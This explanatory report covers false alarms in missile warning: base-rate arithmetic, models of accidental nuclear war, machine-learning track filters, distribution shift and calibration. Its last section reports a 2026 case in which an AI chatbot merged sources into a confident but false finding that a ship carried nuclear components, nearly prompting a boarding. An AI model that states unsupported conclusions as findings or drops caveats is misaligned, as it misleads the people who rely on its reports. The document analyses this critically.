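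Officers and leaders have to estimate the base rate, and tension can raise their estimate even when the adversary's plans haven't changed. Leaders who think the chance of an attack is one in a thousand when it is really one in a million will treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real when the actual figure is 1%. They may also count the same evidence twice, for example by letting an ambiguous missile track convince them that an attack is near and then treating that track as independent confirmation of the attack.

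Warning procedures can add to this effect, since in a crisis NORAD could reach high confidence from one type of sensor. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure. According to Bruce Blair, quoted in the preprint of Barrett and colleagues' 2013 paper, it treated such a failure as a sign of attack during a nuclear crisis. Russian doctrine was somewhat similar in treating an attack on key parts of the warning system as the possible start of a first strike.

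With the invented numbers, an alarm in calm times is 99% likely to be real if both sensors have to agree and their errors are independent. In a crisis, an alarm from one sensor is 91% likely to be real if an attack has become a thousand times more likely, but only 50% likely if an attack has become a hundred times more likely. Accepting an alarm from one sensor can therefore make alarms less trustworthy even when the danger has grown. Waiting for a second sensor may leave no time to respond, but relying on one means accepting more false alarms when leaders are most inclined to believe them.

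### Ten million images a day

Missile-warning crews assess a limited number of events. NORAD's duty officers held about ten conferences a day in 1983. Software that searches satellite photographs examines far more cases, so even a low error rate produces many errors.

In another invented example, a program examines 10 million images a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, producing about 10,000 false alerts a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, the work of more than 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts without breaks. If ten of the images really show what the analysts are looking for, and the program flags all ten, the analysts will open an average of about a thousand alerts for each real find, which takes over 80 hours. They may also become less attentive after so many false alerts.

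Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the daily checking to about 83 hours. But if the agency then bought ten times as many images, checking would take as long as before, because more images produce more false alerts without increasing the number of armies preparing to attack. Examining more cases also turns up more coincidences. Even if independent errors coincided in only one in 100 million cases, as in the two-sensor example, a system that examined 10 million cases a day would produce a false joint alarm about every ten days.

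An agency can limit its workload by checking only the highest-scoring alerts. This amounts to raising the threshold, so the agency will not examine real preparations for war that score low.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

The rates used so far are invented. Researchers who want to know how likely a false alarm is to start a nuclear war need real ones, but they can't measure them directly because no such war has happened. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for such limited data and uses Bayesian reasoning instead. That makes a calculation possible, but *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that the probabilities may themselves be fuzzy when they are based on so little evidence.

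Paté-Cornell and Neu's *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (1985) treated the American warning and command system as a chain of sensors, communication links and computers, each of which could fail. This early analysis borrowed formal methods from engineering, which analysts had developed in the 1970s to assess the safety of nuclear reactors, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Paté-Cornell and Neu proposed a way to calculate, for each of four launch policies, the probability that the United States would strike by accident and the probability that it would be unable to respond to a real attack. The policies ranged from waiting for missiles to land to launching on warning. A launch policy works much like an alarm threshold, because launching earlier reduces the risk of being unable to respond but relies on weaker evidence.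 They described their analysis of how many weapons would survive a first strike as "very crude".

Marsh, writing in the same year, compared two of these policies. Launch under attack means ordering retaliation before the incoming missiles land, and she used the term for a policy that waits until both infrared satellites and radar report an attack. She used launch on warning for a policy that acts on a report from only one type of sensor. At her rate of one false alarm a year, she estimated that the expected wait for an accidental war under launch on warning was at least one year. It could be longer because the false alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the President. For launch under attack, her estimate was the 19,500 years mentioned earlier.

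The difference comes from assuming that errors are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both types of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about once a century. Another of her results shows that the expected wait is a poor measure of danger. For missiles launched from submarines, which arrive sooner, she calculated a wait of about 58,400 years, because a second false alarm has less time to coincide with the first. But a shorter flight actually makes a mistake more likely, because people have less time to discover the error.

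Wallace and colleagues modeled the danger that people would fail to resolve an alarm before they had to decide how to respond. The time available to resolve it was central to their model. They concluded that with fast-arriving missiles there would be almost no time to decide unless a country launched on warning.

Having less time to decide makes an unresolved alarm much more likely. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of y minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), a formula that Barrett and colleagues later used for the same step. If alarms take one minute to resolve on average, about 2% are still open after four minutes and about 14% after two. NORAD's 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year would mean about 21 in a 30-day crisis, or 42 if the Soviet Union had as many. The chance that at least one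 of the 42 would remain unresolved is about 54% with four minutes to decide and over 99% with two. The one-minute average is invented, but the calculation shows how alarms that are individually easy to resolve can produce a result like the 50% that Wallace and colleagues reported.

Sennott and Crissey, two of the three researchers behind the 1986 paper, had built an earlier model. Marsh objected to it because it treated every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that an unresolved one would automatically lead to retaliation. She counted six threat assessment conferences instead, but they are also a poor basis for an estimate.

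Paté-Cornell gives an example from the space shuttle. In 1990 she and a colleague estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through a failure of its heat-shield tiles at about one in 1,000 per flight, partly because technicians had found poorly bonded tiles. A contractor later counted only tiles lost in flight, one in 68 flights, and reduced the estimate to one in 3,000. Two more tiles then came off, and the estimate returned to about one in 1,000. Common warning signs give a steadier estimate than rare failures, as long as they really are early stages of the accident. Probably not all of NORAD's conferences were early stages of an accident, since many concerned Soviet test launches that had been correctly detected.

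Barrett and colleagues made the most complete of these calculations in 2013. Wallace and colleagues had estimated the danger during a crisis, and Barrett and colleagues also estimated how often crises occur. They put the annual chance of a US–Russian crisis at between zero and 6%, most likely 2%, because there had been one such crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in about 50 years. They assumed that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days, that Russian warning systems worked much like American ones, and that false alarms still occurred at the American rates of 1977 to 1983. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges.

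The average result was a 2% chance per year that either country would launch nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. The median was 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. Over 50 years, the chance of such a war would be about 1% at the bottom of that range and about 97% at the top, so we can't conclude from the model whether it is very unlikely or almost certain. About half of the average risk came from calm periods. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1%.

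The weakest input is the probability that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response. They estimated this probability by first treating every value from zero to one as equally likely, then updating on the cases that had ended without a launch. With one such case, this method gives an average chance of one in three that the next alarm would end in a launch. That number comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. They also acknowledge that lowering the rate of false alarms reduced the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because fewer past alarms meant less evidence that alarms end safely.

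The other important inputs are old or secret. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and the researchers had no comparable Russian figures. They thought they had probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, but also that the model might understate the total risk because it left out many ways the system could fail. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single value.

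They also checked the result against history. Thirty-seven years without such a war would be unlikely if the annual risk were above 8%, so the record is compatible with their 2% estimate and with almost any smaller number. The absence of war also doesn't prove that the risk was small. Kempkey and colleagues make this point about smaller conflicts that might have drawn in the great powers during the Cold War. They attribute the record of zero to the successful, "and sometimes barely successful", management of a continuously high risk.

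Agreement between models is also weak support. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long argued for this kind of analysis, estimated the annual risk of a US–Russian nuclear war at around 1%, close to the median estimate of Barrett and colleagues. But his estimate covers all causes of war, while theirs covers only false alarms, and they took their figures for the chance of a crisis from him. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman himself sees significant challenges in transferring these methods from nuclear power and spaceflight to deterrence.

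The models are more useful for identifying changes that would reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, they would have more time to resolve an alarm. When Barrett and colleagues assumed this, the median annual risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. When they assumed that only one country did so, it fell to 0.5%. They also found that taking both countries' forces off alert half of the time would cut the risk by about half, but that result follows almost directly from their assumption that a false alarm can't cause a launch while forces are off alert.

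Later work has been more cautious about giving a number. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, set out 14 interrelated scenarios and listed 60 historical incidents but gave no overall probability, because that would require a more detailed analysis. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that US agencies' methods for assessing the risk of nuclear war, as presented by the agencies, included war games, intelligence-driven assessments and structured discussion among analysts. It recommends that anyone updating a probability after a warning allow for both false alarms and missed signals, and make the dependencies between events explicit. Developers of an AI warning system would therefore need to measure how often its errors on one sensor coincide with its errors on another.

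## Machine learning on satellite and radar data

How much machine learning can lower a detector's false-alarm rate depends on which detection steps it takes over and on its training data.

### From raw readings to an alert

An infrared warning satellite repeatedly measures the brightness of each point in a large area, while a radar sends out pulses and records the echoes. Most of what they pick up is background, such as warm ground, sunlit clouds and hillsides, and the software first tries to remove it. It can subtract earlier infrared images from the newest one, leaving only what has changed. With radar, it can discard echoes from stationary objects by using the Doppler shift, a change in an echo's frequency caused by movement.

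The software then marks any point that stands out by more than a set threshold as a candidate. Designers often decide how many false candidates they can accept, then set the threshold as low as that allows, a rule known as the Neyman–Pearson criterion. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) applies it to a sensor in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million. If the sensor's random noise follows a bell curve, the threshold is about 4.75 times the noise's standard deviation. The exhaust of an intercontinental missile would produce a signal about 780,000 times the noise, so the sensor would almost certainly detect it. The airframe of an SR-71, a very fast spy plane, would produce a signal 7.8 times the noise. The sensor would detect it 99.89% of the time but would almost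 never detect an ordinary jet.

These calculations allow only for random noise. They suggest that a large missile is easy to see from space and that it is harder to reject other real sources of bright light, such as the sunlit clouds of 1983. Even so, at one false candidate per million tests, noise would produce about one in every image from a sensor with a million points.

Tracking removes most false candidates caused by random noise, because they seldom form a plausible path from one image or radar sweep to the next. The software uses a candidate's position and speed to predict where the object will be next, then looks for a new candidate nearby.

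The software classifies each surviving track by its speed, shape, altitude and heat signature, meaning how its brightness changes over time. A rocket accelerates for minutes and its brightness changes when a stage drops away, whereas a forest fire stays in one place. The software then compares the track with data from other sources and issues an alert, often with a confidence score. Even a correct alert only identifies the object as a missile. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

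None of this requires machine learning. American air-defence computers matched radar tracks in the 1950s, and Oko's software was classifying bright spots by 1983. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) surveys 30 years of research on finding small, faint objects in infrared images. It separates traditional methods, in which an engineer chooses the formula, from deep learning, which uses neural networks. Tophat, a traditional filter from 1996, keeps bright spots smaller than a set size. The newest goal is software for the last stage of the process, which would combine sensor tracks with video and written intelligence.

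### What the Pentagon asked for in September 2026

The clearest public description of that ambition is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to industry from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The request closed on 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that merges live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should also attribute events to particular adversaries or weapons and keep its models of those weapons current.

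New data must reach the operator's display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The normal flow would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but the software must handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times as much. Bursts seem most likely when a great deal is happening at once, as in a large missile raid, and developers have the fewest real examples of such situations.

DIU also requires confidence scores, transparent reasoning and provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and how it was handled. These requirements are useful because, for example, an officer who can see that an alert rests on one radar can call its operators. Bidders must also document their algorithms and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them.

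But all the numerical targets concern speed and volume. DIU sets no maximum false-alarm rate, no minimum detection rate and no standard for how accurate the confidence scores must be. It lists the ability to validate a model against realistic test cases as a "differentiator", which helps a bid but isn't required. A later contract or a classified document may set these requirements. The omission matters because DIU can follow a successful prototype with a production contract without another competition, so someone will have to define success. Bidders are to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, which probably rules out using most of the real missile-warning archive.

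The alerts can go to an analyst for review, to a person who supervises the process, or into an automated workflow, and DIU wants a direct machine-to-machine link to command-and-control software. DIU doesn't specify which alerts may go where. The two-second objective covers only the time until the data appear, so an analyst could still spend ten minutes reviewing them. In an automated workflow nobody would review them, and the provenance record would mostly be useful to investigators afterwards.

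Companies were already preparing for this market. Peck reports that Northrop Grumman partnered with the AI company Camgian in July 2026 to put AI into air and missile defence, and that BAE and Scale AI have also teamed up.

### Northrop Grumman's software for false tracks

The best public evidence that machine learning can help comes from an older and much narrower project. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes a Space Force plan to filter false tracks out of missile-warning data. The Space Force was tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The false alarms were mostly spurious tracks for operators to dismiss, a much lower level of alarm than a warning to national leaders.

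The two figures imply only five or six real events a month. That seems low during the war in Ukraine, so the figures may not measure quite the same things. Taken at face value, they mean that an operator sees a new track about every seven minutes, around the clock, and that fewer than one in a thousand is real.

Northrop Grumman wrote the software, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, for the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American warning satellites. It analyses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude. According to Sodders, a study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. That would leave about 240 false tracks for each real one, and the operator would see a false track roughly every half hour. On its web page *Ground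 Systems*, Northrop Grumman gives the reduction as 70% and says the software uses archived SBIRS tracks.

An 80% cut is a large improvement for the operators. The claim that no real event was lost is harder to assess, because the number of real tracks in the study is not public. If real tracks were as rare as in daily operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83. Even if all 83 were kept, the true loss rate could be as high as about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. The developers may well have included many more real tracks, which would make the result stronger, but they could still test only on the kinds of launch in the archive.

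What the software does with a track it rejects also matters. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that rejected tracks disappear from the screen. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman executive, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still show a doubtful track to the operator, marked as probably not a missile. Hiding rejected tracks saves more work, but if the software rejects a real missile, nobody has a chance to catch the error. Showing them lets an operator correct the software, but the operator still has to look at every track and may stop looking carefully at those marked as false.

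The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gives 2025 as the start of operational use. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman seems to have announced that this happened. On 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado took over a different system, new data-processing software for FORGE, the ground system that is meant to handle both SBIRS and its successors. FORGE may have incorporated the Northrop Grumman filter or made it unnecessary.

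SciTec (2025), which developed the new software, says the software uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack". This is the most direct public evidence that machine learning is already part of operational American missile warning. SciTec says the software makes the system much more sensitive, so that it detects fainter threats sooner and tracks them for longer. But Stengel had told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and a lower detection threshold in software would tend to do the same. In their announcements, Space Systems Command, which bought the system, and Space Operations Command promise better accuracy but give no false-alarm or detection rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether FORGE reduced both false alarms and missed threats or reduced one by increasing the other.

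### Few real launches to learn from

A model that classifies tracks needs examples of both real and false ones. The SBIRS archive contains many false tracks but gains only five or six real ones a month, or about 65 a year. The real tracks come from test flights, space launches and regional missile attacks, and none comes from a nuclear attack.

A model can learn accidental features of its training examples. If nearly all the long-range launches in the archive were single missiles from known test ranges, the model could become less likely to classify a launch from an unexpected place, or forty launches at once, as missiles. Its developers might not notice, because the model would do well in tests on other launches from the same archive.

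Developers can fill the gap with simulated launches, and DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data in a bidder's favour. A simulation can show the model forty simultaneous launches, but the model learns what its designers believe about missiles, clouds and sensors. The US government has had trouble keeping such simulations current in missile defence. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reports that the Pentagon's weapons testers warned of gaps in the simulations they need to judge new interceptors, and said the Missile Defense Agency had struggled to keep pace with more sophisticated missiles, jamming and countermeasures.

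Civilian research gives an idea of how much accuracy detectors can lose when they are trained on simulated data. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 neural-network detectors on each of three public image collections and tested them on all three. One collection, NUDT, is synthetic, and another, IRSTD-1K, consists of real infrared images. The detector DNANet, trained on part of IRSTD-1K, found 91% of the targets in the rest of it and wrongly marked 14 pixels per million. When trained on NUDT and tested on the same IRSTD-1K images, it found 85% and wrongly marked 76 pixels per million. Thirteen of the 14 detectors wrongly marked more pixels in those images when trained on NUDT than when trained on IRSTD-1K.

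Part of that comes from differences in scenes and targets between the two collections, rather than from the simulation. But a simulated missile attack would also differ from a real one in ways its designers had not planned.

### New weather, new missiles, new satellites

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Weather, a new missile, or a launch on an unusual path can cause it. Stengel acknowledged the problem with new weapons, saying that developers have to add them to the training scenarios. Developers can do this only after intelligence agencies have learned about a weapon, and an adversary might first use it in a war.

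The sensors are changing too. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two of its 1970s-era warning satellites and is preparing a new generation. Griffith (2026), in *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*, on an investors' website, reports that FORGE gained data from another geostationary infrared sensor in October. A new sensor may differ in noise, resolution and colour response, so a model trained on the old sensor's archive may receive data unlike its training data even if no adversary has changed anything. SciTec also says it now delivers improvements to the operational system continuously. This speeds up repairs, but earlier test results become a less reliable guide to the software as it changes.

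Pang and colleagues tested the 14 detectors, trained on IRSTD-1K, on NUDT without retraining them or changing the threshold. All 14 found a smaller share of the targets and wrongly marked more pixels. DNANet's detection rate fell from 91% to 85%, and its wrongly marked pixels rose from 14 to 121 per million. An older network, ACM, did far worse after training on a third collection, SIRST. It wrongly marked 93 pixels per million on SIRST and about 2,600 on NUDT.

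A shift can also make the task easier. The same detectors trained on IRSTD-1K all found a larger share of the targets in SIRST than in IRSTD-1K. Nobody can know in advance whether a new situation will make the task easier or harder.

In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make detectors work better on unfamiliar images. They trained on two of the same three collections and tested on the third. They found that the collections differed mainly in phase, the part of an image's frequency pattern that records where edges and shapes lie, so they added a component that varies phase during training. This component and two other changes cut the number of false pixels that a network called MSHNet produced on unfamiliar images by more than half. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Pang and colleagues.

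| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Targets found | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNANet | IRSTD-1K | IRSTD-1K, new images | 91% | 14 |
| DNANet | IRSTD-1K | NUDT | 85% | 121 |
| DNANet | NUDT | IRSTD-1K | 85% | 76 |
| MSHNet | IRSTD-1K | IRSTD-1K, new images | 93% | 12 |
| MSHNet | SIRST and NUDT | IRSTD-1K | 87% | 112 |
| MSHNet, improved | SIRST and NUDT | IRSTD-1K | 90% | 42 |
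| Tophat filter (1996) | no training | IRSTD-1K | 70% | 621 |

The first four rows are from Pang and colleagues and the last three are from Fu and colleagues, who used somewhat different training methods. Even so, the improved MSHNet wrongly marks more than three times as many pixels on unfamiliar images as the ordinary version does on familiar ones.

Fu and colleagues also tested six traditional methods, which use hand-written formulas instead of training data and so don't suffer from this kind of shift. On IRSTD-1K, these methods found between 62% and 82% of the targets, while the existing neural networks found between 79% and 88% even though they hadn't been trained on such images. Some traditional methods produced fewer false pixels than most of the networks, but the one with the fewest found only 65% of the targets. Replacing the networks with traditional methods would therefore avoid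 distribution shift but cause more errors overall.

These numbers come from detectors that looked at single still images, 256 pixels on a side, and had no tracking step to remove isolated mistakes, so they are not the error rates of a warning satellite. The false-alarm figure also measures area. At 121 pixels per million, a detector wrongly marks about eight pixels in each image, which could be one false target or several. The general pattern probably applies to missile warning too. A detector that does well on familiar data can do much worse on unfamiliar data without any change in its settings.

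Radio astronomy provides a more detailed example of a detector failing on unusual signals. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examined a neural network that searches telescope data from the Breakthrough Listen project for transmissions by extraterrestrial technology. After they stopped training the network, the researchers inserted 15,000 artificial signals into the data. The network missed signals whose shape was unfamiliar. It also missed more signals as they became brighter, even signals of the type it had trained on. Engineers would normally expect the opposite, and the researchers have not yet tested why this happened. If a missile classifier had the same flaw, it could miss a rocket larger than any in its archive.

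The network also flagged one family of radio interference about as readily as real signals. The telescope points alternately at a star and away from it, and a signal that appears in both positions must come from somewhere other than the star, usually Earth. But the network received only the data recorded while the telescope pointed at the star, so it had to classify signals by their appearance, without information about where they came from. A filter that later compared the two positions removed the true detections along with the false alarms. The researchers propose giving the network the data from both positions from the start.

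### Objects close together

DIU says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". A missile can release several warheads, decoys and pieces of debris that travel close together, and several missiles may rise from neighbouring launchers. Every sensor produces some blur, and two objects closer together than the width of the blur look like one. The software may then report one missile when there are three.

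Tracking can fail even when the sensor separates the objects. If two paths cross, the software may add one object's next position to the other's track. The track may then show a sudden turn that no missile could make, and a classifier might reject it as false. Or the track's speed may be an average of the two objects' speeds that matches neither.

The missile count matters because people use it to judge what a warning means, as Petrov did in 1983. Software that merged neighbouring missiles could make a large attack look small, and software that split one missile into several could make a small attack look large.

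Pang and colleagues show that published error rates depend on how researchers match a detector's marks to targets. Researchers usually count a target as found only if the centre of the detector's mark lies within three pixels of the target's centre. When one mark covers two neighbouring targets, its centre may fall between them, and both count as missed. Pang and colleagues also accepted marks that overlapped a target well enough. This raised the detection rate of a network called MTU-Net on the NUDT dataset from 77% to 86%, although its output was the same. Off-centre marks on isolated targets account for part of that difference. Anyone comparing two vendors' detection rates would need to know which rule each used.

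The Pentagon tests sensors on groups of objects. Its testing office, DOT&E, says in its 2025 annual report that a long-range radar tracked a "ballistic missile threat complex" and passed the data to the missile-defence command system. The office gives further information only in a classified report.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If software gives a hundred alerts a score of 90%, about 90 of them should be real. With a poorly calibrated system, only half of those alerts might be real, and an operator could not tell this from the score.

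Distribution shift is one cause of poor calibration, and a change in the base rate is another. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks and is well calibrated on that mixture. A score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1 that a track is a missile. But if the classifier goes to work where there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the odds fall by a factor of 1,200:

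99/1 × 1/1,200 = 0.0825

That is a probability of about 8%, though the screen still shows 99%. Engineers can correct the displayed figure with the same arithmetic if they know the true ratio. They can estimate that ratio for ordinary launches by counting past events, but they have no such record for a nuclear attack.

Experiments by Pang and colleagues give indirect evidence that a given score does not correspond to the same probability on unfamiliar data. Their detectors give each pixel a score between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that it belongs to a target, and mark every pixel above 0.5. DNANet scored nearly nine times as many background pixels above 0.5 on the NUDT dataset as on IRSTD-1K. Pang and colleagues did not set out to test calibration directly, which would require grouping pixels by score and checking what fraction of each group belonged to targets.

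Checking a warning system's scores would be slow. With about 65 real events a year, it would take roughly two years to collect enough high-scoring alerts to distinguish a system that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. By then, the satellites and the software may have changed. A score for a type of attack that has never happened can't be checked until one happens.

This matters most where software passes alerts directly to other software. An analyst who has seen a system make mistakes can learn to discount its scores, but an automated workflow acts on any score above its threshold. DIU's requirement for confidence scores would be more useful if bidders also had to show how reliable the scores are for unfamiliar weather, sensors and missiles.

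### Detecting faulty sensors

A detector would be safer if it could recognise unfamiliar data and flag its score as unreliable. The same ability could reveal a failing sensor, which is one of the uses Agahi proposes for AI. The software learns the normal pattern of a sensor's readings, such as its noise, temperature and response to known stars or radio beacons, and alerts the crew when the readings depart from that pattern.

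Machine learning is in one respect better suited to detecting sensor faults than to recognising an attack, because training data are plentiful. A healthy sensor produces normal readings continuously. Engineers can also create many faults on purpose, by unplugging a part or corrupting a data stream, and then measure how many the software catches. In missile warning, however, the public case for this use rests on argument, because detection and false-alarm figures have been published for rejecting false tracks but not for detecting failing warning satellites or radars.

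The main danger is that a real attack would also look abnormal. Software trained only on peacetime data could classify forty simultaneous launches as a sensor fault, and a crew that trusted this result would miss the attack. The software should therefore prompt a check of the sensor and leave the missile alert in place. The crew would need to decide beforehand how to treat an alert from a suspect sensor, especially in a crisis.

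The placement of monitoring software also matters, because software monitoring only the sensors would not have detected the faulty chip of June 1980, which was in NORAD's communications equipment.

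## Errors in AI-written intelligence reports and outdated target records

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off the operation shortly before its planned start, after discovering that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN reported this on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

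### The report on the Chinese ship

The analyst who wrote the report worked in special operations and began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst then asked a chatbot a question. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

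Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A boarding team was getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. The ship continued on its voyage.

All of this comes from people CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints several paragraphs of CNN's article, and readers can work out from them how many people made each claim.

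| What CNN reported | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The US military planned to intercept the ship | Four people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |

Four people who agree are stronger evidence than one, but they may all have learned of the episode from the same briefing, in which case their accounts are not independent.

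News outlets disagree about who found the error. CNN reports that officials examined a report "put together by a special operations command analyst" and found that a chatbot had helped to produce it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered this, apparently through a misreading of CNN's sentence. The difference matters because an analyst who catches their own mistake before anyone acts on it is a working safeguard, and CNN's account gives no sign that this happened. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while CNN blames the chatbot. Both contributed, since the chatbot supplied the identification and the analyst passed it on.

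It is unclear why the officials looked more closely. If procedure required them to check the evidence before a boarding, the procedure worked, though very late. But if one of them happened to be suspicious, the next false report could go undetected.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, which leaves some doubt about what "entirely false" means. Officials may have learned what was on board, or only found that nothing in the sources supported the chatbot's identification. Either would be a good reason to call off a boarding, but only the first would prove the cargo was harmless.

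The chatbot is also unidentified. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for use in classified systems while giving "virtually no details" of the contracts. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the analyst used one of the best current models or an old one. Knowing this would be useful because The Maritime Executive considers older, cheaper chatbots more prone to false answers, so an upgrade might eliminate a mistake made by an old model.

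The claim that the report "almost started a war" is a prediction about how China would have responded. Biddle goes further, writing that this use of AI could have led to human extinction. A recent case suggests that boarding a ship doesn't always lead to escalation. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in December 2025, seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were meant for Iran's missile programme, and let the vessel go. Boarding a Chinese ship in the middle of a war, over a false nuclear accusation, would have been more serious. The December seizure may also have made the false report easier to believe, since commanders had recently dealt with a similar shipment that was real.

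### The official response

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the command that distributed the report, did not answer CNN's requests for comment. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators asked both officials to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate the incident. They also asked whether AI-enabled targeting had failed in other serious ways that the public did not know about.

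The letter doesn't confirm CNN's account. The senators hold senior positions on committees that oversee intelligence or military spending and policy, but they cited public reports and wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination". IANS points out that they released no evidence of their own.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena, which may help them obtain records. The most useful record would be the chatbot's log, if the command kept one. It would show what the analyst asked, which documents the chatbot used and what it answered, including any caveats that the analyst or the second AI step left out.

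### How a guess can turn into a finding

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on the documents it is given and patterns it learned in training. If the documents don't contain the answer to a question, a confident answer may still be the most likely continuation. The model can invent a detail, such as an item that is not on the manifest. It can also draw a connection between real details that they don't support, which is harder to notice.

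In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps, a trade journal says that uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps, and a caller in an intercepted conversation asks whether "the special order" has left port. A chatbot given all three sources might write that the ship is carrying equipment for an enrichment plant. The sources are accurate, so an analyst who checks the details one by one will find them all correct. But no source supports the connection the chatbot made between them. Food-packing plants also use vacuum pumps, and the special order could be anything.

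Something like this may have happened with the Chinese ship, but nobody outside the government knows, because the analyst's question and the chatbot's full answer are secret. Brittiney V states as fact that words such as "Iran", "China" and "nuclear" tilted the chatbot towards the most dramatic story available, which is plausible but still a guess. The wording of the question could have mattered a great deal. A model asked "What is this cargo?" would be less likely to write about nuclear weapons than one asked "Could this cargo be for a nuclear weapons programme?"

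Combining sources also tends to erase the record of where each fact came from. An intercept normally comes with a date, a note on how it was obtained and perhaps a warning that the translation is uncertain. An analyst who reads it alongside a manifest can see which facts came from which document. When a chatbot merges the two into one sentence, that information is lost unless the software preserves it, and the reader cannot tell whether the word "nuclear" came from the manifest, an intercept, a website or the model itself. Secrecy makes the problem worse because many recipients of a report cannot see the intercepts behind it and may assume that they contain the decisive evidence.

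In the second AI step, the analyst had the finding rewritten as a standard report, which probably made the mistake harder to see. A raw chatbot answer is recognizable, but officers associate a standard report with trained analysts and supervisors. Schuler writes that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Rewriting can also change the meaning. If the first answer said the cargo "could be consistent with" nuclear use, a model asked for a crisp summary may drop the hedge. There is no public evidence that this happened here.

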